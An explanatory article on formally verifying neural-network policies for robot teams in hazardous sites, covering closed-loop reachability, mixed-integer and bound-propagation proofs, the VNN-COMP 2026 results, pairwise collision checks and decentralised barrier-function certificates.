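# Formal verification of learned policies for robot teams in hazardous environments

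## What is being verified when a robot team learns its policy?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to software, using programs such as model checkers. A model checker explores every possible execution of a model and either confirms the requirement or returns an execution that breaks it. Formal verification of robot teams that learn their behaviour is much newer, and most results so far concern single robots, small teams or simulations.

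Verification checks the team's policy, the rule that maps what a robot observes, including messages from other robots, to its next action. In a learned team the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose many numerical parameters are set by training. Because no programmer wrote the rule, programmers can't predict what the robot will do by reading it. That is tolerable in a laboratory but less so in a mine or a nuclear plant, where operators want autonomous machines in order to keep people out, as Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*.

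In an invented example that illustrates the definitions, three drones inspect a contaminated hall. Each flies at up to 1 m/s and chooses a new action every 0.1 s. Two drones collide when their centres are less than 0.5 m apart. Position estimates are accurate to within 0.05 m.

### How a team learns

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to a team. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model for cooperating robots, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At every step, each robot gets its own partial observation and all robots act at once. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and all the robots' actions, and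 the team receives one shared reward. A solution is a joint policy, made up of one policy per robot, each using only what that robot has observed.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, describe a simulated drone team that must capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each drone observes 14 numbers covering its position and velocity, any target within two cells, and its number of neighbours. It sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within 8 cells. The team develops its own use of these messages during training. Each drone applies learned weights to the messages it receives, then stays put or moves in one of four directions.

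The reward in that study was +10 for each captured target, +100 for capturing all three, −1 for each collision and −0.01 for each time step, so one capture offsets ten collisions. The drones learned to collide rarely, but nothing in the reward forced them to. More generally, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* that when safety enters only as a penalty in the reward, even the theoretically optimal policy may violate it.

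Learning in a team adds problems, which *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects* (2026) lists as non-stationarity, scalability and credit assignment. Non-stationarity means that drones B and C change while A learns, so the same move by A has different consequences from one week of training to the next. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which robot earned a reward that all of them received. The usual remedy is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use the simulator's full state and every robot's policy, but once deployed, each robot has only its own observations and the messages that reach it. The object to verify is therefore the deployed team with its partial views, which can behave worse than any controller that sees the whole hall.

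The other way to learn a policy is imitation, in which the network is trained to copy the recorded choices of a human or algorithmic expert, without trial and error of its own. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, warn that such policies can overfit their recordings, and that learned policies in general cope badly with situations unlike those in training. For example, if the expert never let two drones drift within a metre of each other, the recordings don't show what to do when that happens.

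With either approach, verification usually starts after training has ended and the parameters are frozen. If the drones kept learning inside the hall, their policies would change and the proof would no longer cover them.

### The network alone and the closed loop

Every 0.1 s, drone A estimates its position, reads the messages from B and C, and runs its network. The network's output drives the motors, and the resulting motion, which also depends on the air, changes what all three drones observe next. The closed loop is the whole system of policies, physics and environment, which affect one another at every step.

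Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a system with a single controller as

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

where x is the present state, F(x) the way the system moves of its own accord, u(x) the network's output, B the effect of that output on the state, ε a disturbance, and δ the length of the time step. The disturbance may take any value in a stated set, so one present state leads to a set of possible next states. For a team, x must hold the states of all the robots and u the outputs of all their networks. It has to hold more than positions and velocities, too. A policy with memory, like the recurrent networks that Farooq and Iqbal trained, can act differently in the same place depending on what it remembers, so the contents of the memory belong to the state, and so do messages still in transit. The formula also gives the network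 the true state. The drones in the hall get estimates, and the model must include the 0.05 m of error or the proof will concern drones with perfect sight.

The property being verified must also account for the model's time step. A model that moves in steps of 0.1 s does not represent the moments in between, when two drones flying at each other can close the gap by as much as 0.2 m. If the true distance is at least 0.6 m at two successive steps, it can shrink by at most 0.1 m between them before it has to grow again, so it never falls below 0.5 m. Each drone's estimated position can also be off by 0.05 m, so the estimated distance must be at least 0.7 m at every step. Verifying this guarantees a true distance of at least 0.5 m only if the assumed top speed and error bound are right.

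According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), most verification methods for neural networks ignore the feedback loop between the network and the system it controls. They address the open-loop problem of showing that the network's outputs satisfy some condition for a given set of inputs. Research on ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turn advisories to keep them clear of intruders, illustrates this gap. The system's designers proposed compressing its very large rule table into 45 small neural networks. Many researchers have since studied these networks, but most of their work concerns open-loop statements such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network orders a turn".

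Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the networks together with the equations of flight. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, they found encounters that end in a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. An open-loop statement can miss such collisions because it concerns a single advisory, and a collision depends on how the aircraft responds to a series of them. The study covers an early prototype and two aircraft, only one of which takes advisories. In the hall, all three drones run learned policies, which gives the networks more ways to interact, so there is even less reason to trust a check of each network by itself.

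### Three kinds of property

A property is a precise statement about behaviour that somebody wants checked. Garg and colleagues use the classical division into safety and liveness properties from temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with statements about time. A safety property requires that something bad never happen, such as two drones coming closer than 0.5 m. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, for example that the team photographs every part of the hall. Farooq and Iqbal add cooperation properties, which concern how the robots make use of one another. One such property would be that when a drone detects a radiation hot spot in the hall, at least one other drone receives its report within a second.

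Safety and liveness properties can conflict. Three drones that never take off satisfy the separation property but don't do their task, and Garg and colleagues list achieving both high safety and good task performance as an open problem for learned teams. No finite flight can refute a claim that something will "eventually" happen, so in practice people add a deadline to liveness properties, such as "within ten minutes", which a ten-minute flight can refute.

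Properties can involve a single robot or the whole team. Each drone can keep clear of the walls on its own, so a verifier can check wall clearance one drone at a time. Checking separation between drones requires the states of at least two drones at once. Keeping the team's radio network connected, which Garg and colleagues also class as safety, can depend on where every robot is.

A property may also specify a probability. Farooq and Iqbal require a collision probability of at most 1% over a 200-step mission, and at least a 50% chance of capturing all the targets in that time. Whether a 1% risk is acceptable depends on the consequences of a collision, which are minor on a simulated grid.

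### Proofs and tests

A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false in the model. It is complete if it proves every true property and finds a violation of every false one. Verifiers are sound but often incomplete, because large networks and nonlinear physics take too much computation to analyze exactly.

Reachability analysis computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every behaviour possible in the model and perhaps some impossible ones. Suppose it shows that after one second drone A must be somewhere in one box and drone B somewhere in another. If the boxes are at least 0.5 m apart, the drones cannot collide at that instant. If the boxes are closer, the result is inconclusive, because the drones may really be able to collide or A may never reach the near corner of its box. Akinwande and colleagues describe the standard solution, which is to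 split the problem into smaller pieces and compute tighter bounds on each until every piece is proved or one yields a genuine counterexample. The drawback is that this can create many pieces to check.

Bak and Tran call their method sound and complete in a sense they define. They round the aircraft's state to a coarse grid before it enters the network, then refine the grid until they either prove the rounded system safe or find a collision in the original one. A safety proof covers only the rounded system, so an operator would have to fly that version for the guarantee to apply.

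A test runs the closed loop from particular starting points and records what happens. Falsification is testing that searches for runs that break the property. One collision is enough to disprove a claim that the robots never collide, but Manganaris and colleagues stress that failing to find a violation does not prove that the property holds. Tests without a violation can still support a statistical claim. If a thousand independent simulated missions produce no collision, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of missions end in one, provided that future missions resemble the simulated ones. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) identifies this assumption as the weak point of simulation-based checks, because their conclusions depend heavily on how well the sampled conditions cover the real ones.

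Tests need no equations, and a team can fly in a detailed simulator or a real hall with networks far too large for any current prover. A proof covers every starting point in its stated set, including those nobody thought to try, but only in a model simple enough to reason about.

### Why a team is harder than a robot

If one robot can be in S states, N robots can be in S^N joint states. On Farooq and Iqbal's grid, a drone has 400 possible positions, so three drones have 64 million joint positions and seven have about 1.6 × 10^18. When Farooq and Iqbal also include velocity, messages, captured targets and a short memory, they count roughly 94 million states for one drone and 8.8 × 10^15 for two.

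These figures are upper bounds. The model checker reached only about 160,000 states per pair when it applied the movement rules from the starting positions, because most combinations can never arise. But that grid world is unusually simple, since drones move one cell at a time and the environment itself adds no randomness. Real drones have continuous positions and velocities, which in three dimensions take six numbers per drone, or eighteen for the team in the hall. A method that uses ten grid values for each of these numbers needs a million points for one drone and 10^18 for three.

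The neural networks also make verification harder. In 2023, Garg and colleagues judged neural network verification generally intractable beyond a few hundred neurons and knew of no one who had applied it to robot teams. The tools have improved since, but Akinwande and colleagues, writing in September 2026 about systems with one controller, still call scalability the central obstacle.

Besides size, verification is difficult because each robot's learned behaviour is part of the others' environment. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) observes that even when every other agent's policy is known and fixed, the environment usually looks highly random to any one agent. Drone A does not see what B sees, so it cannot work out what B will do. A proof about A therefore needs assumptions about B and C, the proofs about B and C need assumptions about A, and someone has to show that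 these assumptions all hold at once. Checking the drones two at a time can miss conflicts, because A may avoid B by swerving into the path of C. Garg and colleagues ask how a pairwise analysis can account for conflicts among more than two robots. Retraining B alone, even to improve it, can invalidate what was proved about A.

### What a hazardous site adds

Much of robot safety relies on a person who can step in. Manganaris and colleagues describe runtime monitors, programs that check a robot's behaviour during operation, as a way to halt a policy so that a user can intervene. In a contaminated hall, there may be no user within reach. Halting also doesn't make a drone safe, because it must then either hover while its battery drains or find somewhere to land. The closed loop being verified must therefore include whatever takes over from the learned policy.

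Farrell and colleagues report two cases that show what else robots may lack in hazardous environments. One is a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and the radio signal can fail. Its engineers concentrated on making it return by retracing its path, and the hazards they listed ranged from flying too close to a surface to fire or explosion. The other is an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. It senses its surroundings by sonar, drifts in currents that its designers only partly know, and has limited communication. Both cases involve a single robot, but a team in the same places would also lose the messages its members' policies depend on.

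Each of these conditions undermines a particular number or set in the model. A poor map leaves the exact unsafe region unknown. Dust on a lens or radiation damage to a camera can push the position error past 0.05 m. A lost radio link removes an input that the network had throughout training, but the network still produces an output. In an office, someone would pick up a drone with a flat battery and recharge it, but in the hall it stays where it came down. It is then an unmapped obstacle, so a liveness failure for one drone becomes a safety problem for the other two.

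### Model, site and property

The word "verified" can hide three separate questions, and evidence on one of them does not carry over to the others.

Whether the property is true in the model is a matter of mathematics and computing power, and a sound method can settle it conclusively. For the hall, proving the property means showing that the estimated distance between any two drones stays at or above 0.7 m at every step, for every starting position and disturbance the model allows.

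Only measurement can show whether the model matches the site. If dirt on the cameras raises each drone's position error to 0.2 m, two drones that appear to be 0.7 m apart may be only 0.3 m apart. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies to these drones.

A verification tool checks whatever property it is given, even if that property leaves out important hazards. The drones could keep their 0.5 m distance in the model and in the hall and still fly into a pipe, or blow contaminated dust off the floor with their rotors, because the property covers neither pipes nor dust. The engineers on the mine-inspection project derived their safety requirements from a hazard analysis, which takes people who know the site.

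## Can a proof cover the trained networks themselves?

A proof can cover the trained networks themselves if the networks are small and the model of the robots' motion is simple. Such a proof uses the trained parameters unchanged and covers every input in a stated range. Some researchers check a stand-in instead. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, distilled their drones' networks into decision trees, but a proof about a tree does not automatically hold for the network it was distilled from.

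Such proofs are possible because the networks consist of simple parts. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Anyone who knows which neurons are active can write the whole network as one linear formula. But checking every pattern of active and inactive neurons is impractical, because n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allow up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

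### Two drones flying at each other

Suppose two of the drones in the contaminated hall fly straight at each other with perfect sensors. The gap g between their centres is between 0.5 and 1.8 m. Each drone has a network with a single neuron, which sets the drone's speed to v = ReLU(g − 0.8). At a gap of 1.8 m each drone flies at 1 m/s, and at 0.8 m or less it hovers. In a step of 0.1 s each drone covers 0.1v metres, so the next gap is g − 0.2v. The property to prove is that the next gap is at least 0.5 m.

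Mixed-integer programming turns the neuron into linear inequalities with one extra variable, δ, which must be 0 or 1:

v ≥ 0

v ≥ g − 0.8

v ≤ 1.0·δ

v ≤ g − 0.8 + 0.3·(1 − δ)

The inequalities force v to be 0 when δ = 0, which is the inactive case, and to equal g − 0.8 when δ = 1. The constants 1.0 and 0.3 come from the range of g − 0.8, which is −0.3 to 1.0. A solver then minimizes g − 0.2v subject to all four inequalities. The minimum is 0.5 m, which occurs when the two drones are already 0.5 m apart and hovering, so the property holds.

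A satisfiability solver uses the same constraints to search for a counterexample, here a starting gap that leads to a next gap below 0.5 m. If the neuron is active, g is at least 0.8 and the next gap is 0.8g + 0.16, which is at least 0.8 m. If the neuron is inactive, the gap stays the same, at 0.5 m or more. Neither case allows a next gap below 0.5 m, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and no counterexample exists. In a larger network, the solver records why a combination of active and inactive neurons failed and skips every other combination that would fail for the same reason.

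Both techniques are exact, apart from rounding in the solver. In the worst case, though, each further neuron doubles the work.

### Trading precision for speed

Bound propagation avoids most of that work by passing ranges through the network, layer by layer. In the example, g lies in [0.5, 1.8], so g − 0.8 lies in [−0.3, 1.0] and v in [0, 1]. Plain intervals don't track how v depends on g, so the method combines the smallest g with the largest v and raises a false collision alarm, with a next gap of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 m. To reach that gap, the drones would have to fly at 1 m/s while 0.5 m apart, but their networks output that speed only at 1.8 m.

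Splitting the range of starting gaps at g = 0.8 m makes the proof possible. For starting gaps between 0.5 and 0.8 m, the drones hover, and the next gap is at least 0.5 m. For starting gaps between 0.8 and 1.8 m, the interval calculation gives a next gap of at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 m. These two ranges cover every starting gap, so the property is proved.

The calculation also shows that the next gap is never above 1.8 m. The next gap is therefore within the original range, so the same argument applies to every later step and the one-step proof holds for all time. A set that the system cannot leave once it is inside is called an inductive invariant.

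A middle way is to propagate linear formulas instead of plain numbers. Between −0.3 and 1.0, the graph of the ReLU function lies on or below the straight line that joins its end points, so v ≤ (g − 0.5)/1.3. Putting this into g − 0.2v gives a lower bound that is smallest at g = 0.5, where it equals 0.5 m, which proves the property without any split. In a network with many layers, the slack from each straight line adds up, and splitting becomes necessary again. Most of the strongest tools therefore use branch and bound, in which they compute fast bounds, split the input range or fix a neuron as active or inactive wherever the bounds are inconclusive, and repeat.

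### What verifiers manage in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools on a main track of 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (about 94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. It also ranked first of seven tools the year before, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The tool combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor.

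A robot engineer shouldn't expect to succeed 94% of the time, because the entrants voted on which problems would count in the main track and could tune their tools to them. Many of the problems were also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that runs a quick search for counterexamples and then bound propagation without splitting, settled 46% of the problems.

Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, as some of the competition's benchmarks show:

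| Benchmark | What the tools had to check | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | An image label survives small changes to some or all pixels | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| MetaRoom | An indoor object's label survives a tiny camera movement | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 |
| ACAS Xu | A turn advisory is right for a range of encounters | 13,000 | 5 |
| cersyve | A safety certificate holds for a controller's whole state space | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
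| LSNC-ReLU | A controller stabilises a simplified quadrotor | 275 | 6 |

The benchmarks with the largest networks test the narrowest properties. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A drone that drifts 5 cm in the hall moves its camera several thousand times as far. The two benchmarks in the bottom rows come closest to what a robot team needs, because they include the system's motion and, in cersyve, every state within stated limits. However, their networks are far smaller, and each benchmark involves only a single controller.

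Until 2026, the competition's standard file format could not describe a property involving several networks, so anyone checking how two drones behave together first had to merge their networks into one. The new version allows several networks, and every benchmark in the main track is now available in it.

Software that implements a sound method can still have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Errors are hard to detect when one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore include some problems with known answers, including networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. They eventually want to require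 each tool to output its proof so that others can check it.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a drone's computer rounds at every step, and different computers may round differently. In the two-drone example, the smallest next gap is exactly the required 0.5 m, so a rounding error could in principle break the property. If the drones start at least 0.51 m apart, then by the same argument they stay at least 0.51 m apart at every later step, which leaves a margin of one centimetre.

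### 780 policies for one robot

Exact verification had already proved useful for a real robot in 2022. For *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained 780 policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. Its seven laser sensors measure distances of up to a metre. Each policy is a network with two layers of 16 neurons that chooses whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. All 780 policies succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs, so their success rates gave little reason to prefer one to another.

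The researchers used Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving, to check six properties of each policy. Three prohibited driving into an obstacle that the robot could sense and still turn away from, and three prohibited endless turning on the spot. Of the 780 policies, 778 violated at least one property, and 752 could cause a collision. The team reproduced violations on the physical robot. They also tried a gradient attack, which searches for bad inputs by following the slope of the network's output, but it missed a third of the collision violations that Marabou found.

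Marabou considers every combination of sensor readings within the stated limits, however rare, and a single bad combination is enough to fail a policy, so these figures don't measure how often the robots would crash. The result shows that a policy with a high success rate can still have specific, reproducible faults, and that a verifier can identify the few policies without them. Of the two policies that passed, one was much more conservative and needed twice as much clear space as the other before it would move forward.

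Long runs are still hard to check, even for a network with 32 neurons, because each extra step adds another copy of the network to the constraints. Checks of a single step usually took seconds, checks of two steps took minutes, and checks of a full circle of twelve turns took hours. About 10% of all queries reached the 12-hour limit, all of them twelve-step checks. To get that far, Amir and colleagues had to set the robot to turn by 30 degrees, the same angle that separated its sensors, so that each turn shifted the readings along by one place. Otherwise, they would have needed a map to connect one step's readings with the next.

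### Forward and backward reachability

Reachability analysis avoids stacking copies of the network. The forward version computes all the states that can follow from the starting set, encloses them in a simple shape, and uses that shape as the starting set for the next step. The errors from these enclosures accumulate. With plain intervals, the lower bound on the gap between the two drones falls to 0.3 m after one step, 0.1 m after two, and below zero after three, although the real gap never drops below 0.5 m.

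Tighter bounds help with this, but they don't solve a problem that Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett illustrate in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) with one moving robot and one stationary robot. From some starting points the moving robot passes the other on the left, and from others on the right. A forward set has to contain both routes. If the set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it also contains the space between the routes, where the stationary robot is. The analysis then reports a possible collision even though no simulated run ends in one. A policy that avoids the other robot by a wider margin on both sides makes this worse, because it spreads the set further. Splitting the starting set can separate the routes, but it requires computing many more sets.

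Backward reachability analysis starts from the collision and computes which states lead to it under the given policies. Those states form the backprojection set, which excludes states from which the drones pass safely on either side. For the two approaching drones, the unsafe set consists of all gaps below 0.5 m. Under the networks, only gaps already below 0.5 m lead to gaps below 0.5 m. The backprojection set therefore lies entirely inside the unsafe set, and drones that start at least 0.5 m apart stay at least that far apart.

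The backprojection set depends on the commands the trained networks give. Two drones 0.6 m apart could collide if both flew forward at 1 m/s, since the gap would shrink to 0.4 m. An analysis that allowed any permitted command would therefore have to count 0.6 m as dangerous. The trained networks make the drones hover at that distance, so 0.6 m is not in the backprojection set.

### How ReBAR verifies a pair

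Backward analysis was first developed for single robots that avoid fixed obstacles. In a team, each robot must avoid other robots, which move under the control of other networks. Two drones can collide almost anywhere in the hall, so a backprojection set in the hall's own coordinates would cover nearly all of it and be of no use. Dong and colleagues' method, ReBAR, therefore uses relative coordinates and describes a pair by p, the position of robot j minus the position of robot i. Wherever the two robots are, they collide only when p is close to zero. In the experiments, the collision set is a square around zero.

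The exact backprojection set can have a complicated shape, so ReBAR encloses it in a convex polygon and computes one side at a time. For each side they choose a direction a and solve this problem:

minimise a·p(t)

subject to: the state of the team at time t lies in the allowed region, the next state follows from the robots' dynamics and networks, and p(t+1) lies in the collision set.

If the minimum is b, every relative position that leads to a collision satisfies a·p ≥ b. This inequality defines a half-plane, and the half-planes for all the chosen directions together enclose the polygon. Each problem is a mixed-integer program with one binary variable for every ReLU neuron whose state the bounds do not determine. The robots' equations of motion must be known and linear, and their networks must be piecewise linear. The networks may receive inaccurate measurements if the error stays within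 a fixed bound, in which case the error becomes another variable in the optimisation.

The final test is whether the polygon, which contains every position from which the next step is a collision, lies inside the collision set. If it does, the pair is safe. Suppose the robots are not in collision now. Then p is outside the collision set and therefore outside the polygon, so the next step is not a collision. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

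The induction requires the robots to stay inside the allowed region, because the optimisation does not cover states outside it. If a gust pushes a drone out of that region, the proof no longer applies. The proof also covers only the moments at which the model takes a step. In the experiments, each robot could move by a full unit along each axis per step, and the collision square reached one unit in each direction. A pair could therefore cut across a corner of the square between two steps without being inside it at either step.

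Momentum creates a harder problem, because two heavy drones just outside collision distance and closing fast will collide at the next step whatever their networks do. If the allowed region includes such states, the polygon extends beyond the collision set and the test fails. Proving such drones safe requires separating safe from unsafe combinations of position and speed, using a barrier function.

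Dong and colleagues tried ReBAR on two simulated robots whose networks had learned from a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a standard hand-written method for avoiding collisions. Computing the polygon took about 11 seconds. It did not fit inside the collision set, so the pair failed the test even though the networks closely copied a good method. The dangerous positions had the second robot to the lower right of the first, as expected, since the second robot's goal lay to the upper left of the first's and their paths crossed. Simulations confirmed that collisions occur in that area.

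For pairs that fail, the polygon is still useful during operation. A small linear program checks whether the robots' current position estimates, with their margins of error, overlap the polygon. If they don't, no collision can happen at the next step. The check doesn't involve the networks and takes about 1.4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for drones that choose an action every 0.1 seconds. To look further ahead, one can compute which positions lead into the polygon, then which lead into those, and so on. The experiments went back five steps.

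The only pair that the paper reports as proved safe is the one in which the second robot stands still.

### From pairs to teams

ReBAR-MA applies the same method to every pair of robots in a larger team. Ten robots form 45 pairs, which a computer can process in parallel. The paper claims that the whole team is safe if every pair passes.

Not every kind of pairwise check proves that the whole team is safe. Suppose drones B and C hover 0.55 m apart and would stay there if left alone. Drone A approaches B from the side opposite C, and B moves 0.1 m toward C to get out of the way. B and C are now 0.45 m apart and have collided. A check that models only B and C would not detect this collision. The step from pairs to teams is valid only if each pair's motion depends on that pair alone, or if the check for each pair covers all possible positions of the other robots.

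Dong and colleagues satisfy the second condition. In their model, each network receives the measured states of all the robots, so B's behaviour can depend on A. The optimisation for B and C ranges over the joint state of the whole team. A's position is therefore a free variable, and the solver will find a position from which A causes B to collide with C, if one exists. The optimisation can leave out the other robots' networks because the next positions of B and C depend only on where all the robots are now, and A's network affects only where A will be next. The induction then works for all pairs at once. If no two robots are in collision at one step, none are at the next.

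The condition makes the test strict. Every pair has to be safe for every arrangement of the other robots in the allowed region, including arrangements the team's own policies would never produce, so a safe team may fail the test. In the model, every robot also has an estimate of every other robot's state. But drones in a contaminated hall see only part of the hall and rely on messages. The check could treat the missing information and the messages as free variables too, but that would make false alarms more likely. Dong and colleagues leave policies with local observations to future work.

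In their tests with teams of two to ten robots, processing each pair took about 200 to 320 seconds. The time grew slowly because a larger team gives each network more inputs but not more neurons. Processing the 45 pairs in a ten-robot team one after another would take about four hours. These tests measured speed and did not prove that a ten-robot team was safe. The robots had not learned to avoid each other, and the results for ten robots include unsafe regions.

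### Policies with memory

ReBAR also assumes that a network's output depends only on its current input. A proof for a drone with memory has to cover everything the memory could contain.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, AAMAS 2025) presents a method for verifying neural policies with memory. It states properties in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate the logic with an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. Properties can be bounded, covering a fixed number of steps, or unbounded, with no time limit.

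The memory makes rough bounds loosen quickly. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a tiny network whose memory holds one number. Interval bounds allow this number to reach 1 after the first step, 2 after the second and 3 after the third, although it is always 0. Their method tries bounds first because they are fast, and if they are inconclusive, it switches to an exact mixed-integer program in which the memory at each step is a variable linked to the memory before it. The bounds still save time there because they show that some neurons are always active or always inactive, so the solver can skip the other case.

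For bounded properties, the exact method always gives an answer if it has enough time. For unbounded properties, the authors prove that no algorithm can settle every case, so their procedures sometimes return "unknown". To prove that something always holds, they look for an inductive invariant, like the range from 0.5 to 1.8 m in the two-drone example, but it must also include the contents of the memory. To disprove that something eventually happens, they look for a run that returns to an earlier state, including the same memory, without the event having occurred, because the robot can then repeat that loop forever. Amir and colleagues used the same idea to find robots that never stop turning.

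They applied the unbounded checks to two standard control problems with a single agent. In the first, a cart has to balance a pole. One policy, with two memory layers of 16 neurons, passed in under 12 seconds for all four limits on the pole's angle, which means it keeps the pole within them forever. A smaller policy failed all four, also within seconds. Running times for exact solvers can be erratic. A third policy, with one layer of 32 neurons, passed at the tightest limit in 41 seconds, but its checks at two looser limits timed out at 10,000 seconds, even though passing at the tightest limit guarantees passing at the looser ones. In the second problem, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright, and the check for a policy with two memory layers of ten neurons timed out at three of four settings.

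The paper compares the new method with earlier ones on a simulated moon lander controlled by a network with two memory layers of 32 neurons. The property to verify was that the lander's tilt stays below a limit after a given number of steps. At ten steps, the new method took 396 to 553 seconds, and the best earlier method took 1,392 to 2,241. The paper describes the improvement as about an order of magnitude, but its table shows a factor of about four at ten steps. The gains are larger at one or two steps, where bounds alone are enough.

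All these environments contain curved functions such as sines, which the researchers approximated with straight-line segments. A proof about the approximation applies to the original equations only if it also accounts for the difference between them.

The team experiments were much more limited. Teams of two and four agents had to spread out over the same number of landmarks, and each agent's network had two memory layers of eight neurons. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps coming back to one. They did not check for collisions. All the team properties were bounded, with time bounds of at most nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. For drones that act every 0.1 s, nine steps is 0.9 seconds of flight.

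## Can one safety certificate cover a team of any size?

The checks described so far apply to one particular team. If a team of ten drones gains an eleventh, someone has to run the checks again with more variables. A safety certificate could avoid this. It is a function that turns the state of the robots into a number, together with a proof that the number never drops below zero while they move. If each robot has its own small certificate that depends only on nearby robots, the same certificate might work for any team, because the number of neighbours that can fit around a robot doesn't depend on the size of the swarm. Researchers have proved a theorem to this effect, but they have had much less success showing that a trained neural network meets its conditions.

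### Three conditions

The usual certificate for safety is a barrier function, h, which must meet three conditions:

1. h is zero or more at every state from which the robots may start.
2. h is negative at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever h is zero or more, dh/dt ≥ −α·h, where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes as the robots move and α is a positive constant.

Conditions 1 and 2 concern only the sign of h, so we call them the sign conditions. Condition 3, the rate condition, lets h fall quickly while h is large, more slowly as h gets smaller, and not at all once h reaches zero. In the worst case h shrinks like h(0)·e^(−αt), which never becomes negative. Since h is negative at every unsafe state, the robots never reach one.

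The two drones that fly straight at each other show how this works. Their networks set each drone's speed to v = ReLU(g − 0.8), where g is the gap between them, and a collision means a gap below 0.5 m. Take h = g − 0.5. It is zero or more at every permitted starting gap and negative in every collision, so the sign conditions hold. In one step of 0.1 s the gap shrinks by 0.2v, which gives

h(next) = h(now) − 0.2·ReLU(h(now) − 0.3)

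When h is zero or more, ReLU(h − 0.3) is never larger than h. Therefore h(next) ≥ 0.8·h(now), which is the rate condition for a system that moves in steps. After ten steps, h is still at least about 11% of its starting value. Like an inductive invariant, this single-step inequality guarantees that h never becomes negative during the flight.

These drones can stop instantly, which real drones can't. Suppose instead that each can brake at 2 m/s². Two drones approaching at v metres per second each need v²/2 metres between them to stop, so a suitable barrier function is h = g − 0.5 − v²/2. At 1 m/s and a gap of 0.9 m, h is −0.1. The drones are still 0.4 m short of a collision, but they can no longer avoid it. Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by 2v per second, so h stays constant and the rate condition holds. A barrier function can therefore account for momentum,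 which made the simple backprojection test fail.

For two drones on a line, h is easy to work out by hand. This becomes very difficult with realistic flight dynamics, limited motor power and a dozen neighbours, so researchers train neural networks to represent h.

Much of this research uses control barrier functions, which only require that some permitted command satisfy the rate condition at each state. Such a function proves that a safe command always exists, but a learned policy may choose a different one. Proving the policy safe therefore requires checking the rate condition with the policy's own commands.

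### When neighbours appear and leave

A single barrier function covering the three drones in the hall would need 18 inputs, and one covering a thousand drones would need 6,000. Decentralised certificates avoid this by giving each robot i its own value h_i, which depends only on that robot and whatever lies within its sensing radius R. Normally every robot uses the same function. Only a limited number of robots can fit inside the radius without colliding, so the function has a fixed maximum number of inputs however large the team is.

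A drone's set of neighbours can change, which creates a difficulty. Suppose drone A has h_A = 0.1 while only B is in range. When C comes into range, the function gets an extra input and its output jumps to −0.2. The rate condition limits how fast h_A may fall as the drones move, but it can't prevent a jump caused by a change in the list of inputs.

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) adds two requirements to rule out such jumps. When a robot is at exactly distance R, neither its presence nor a slight movement may change the value of h_i. One way to meet both requirements is to multiply each neighbour's contribution by a weight such as (1 − d/R)², where d is its distance. The weight and its slope both reach zero at d = R, so the contribution changes smoothly as a neighbour crosses that distance.

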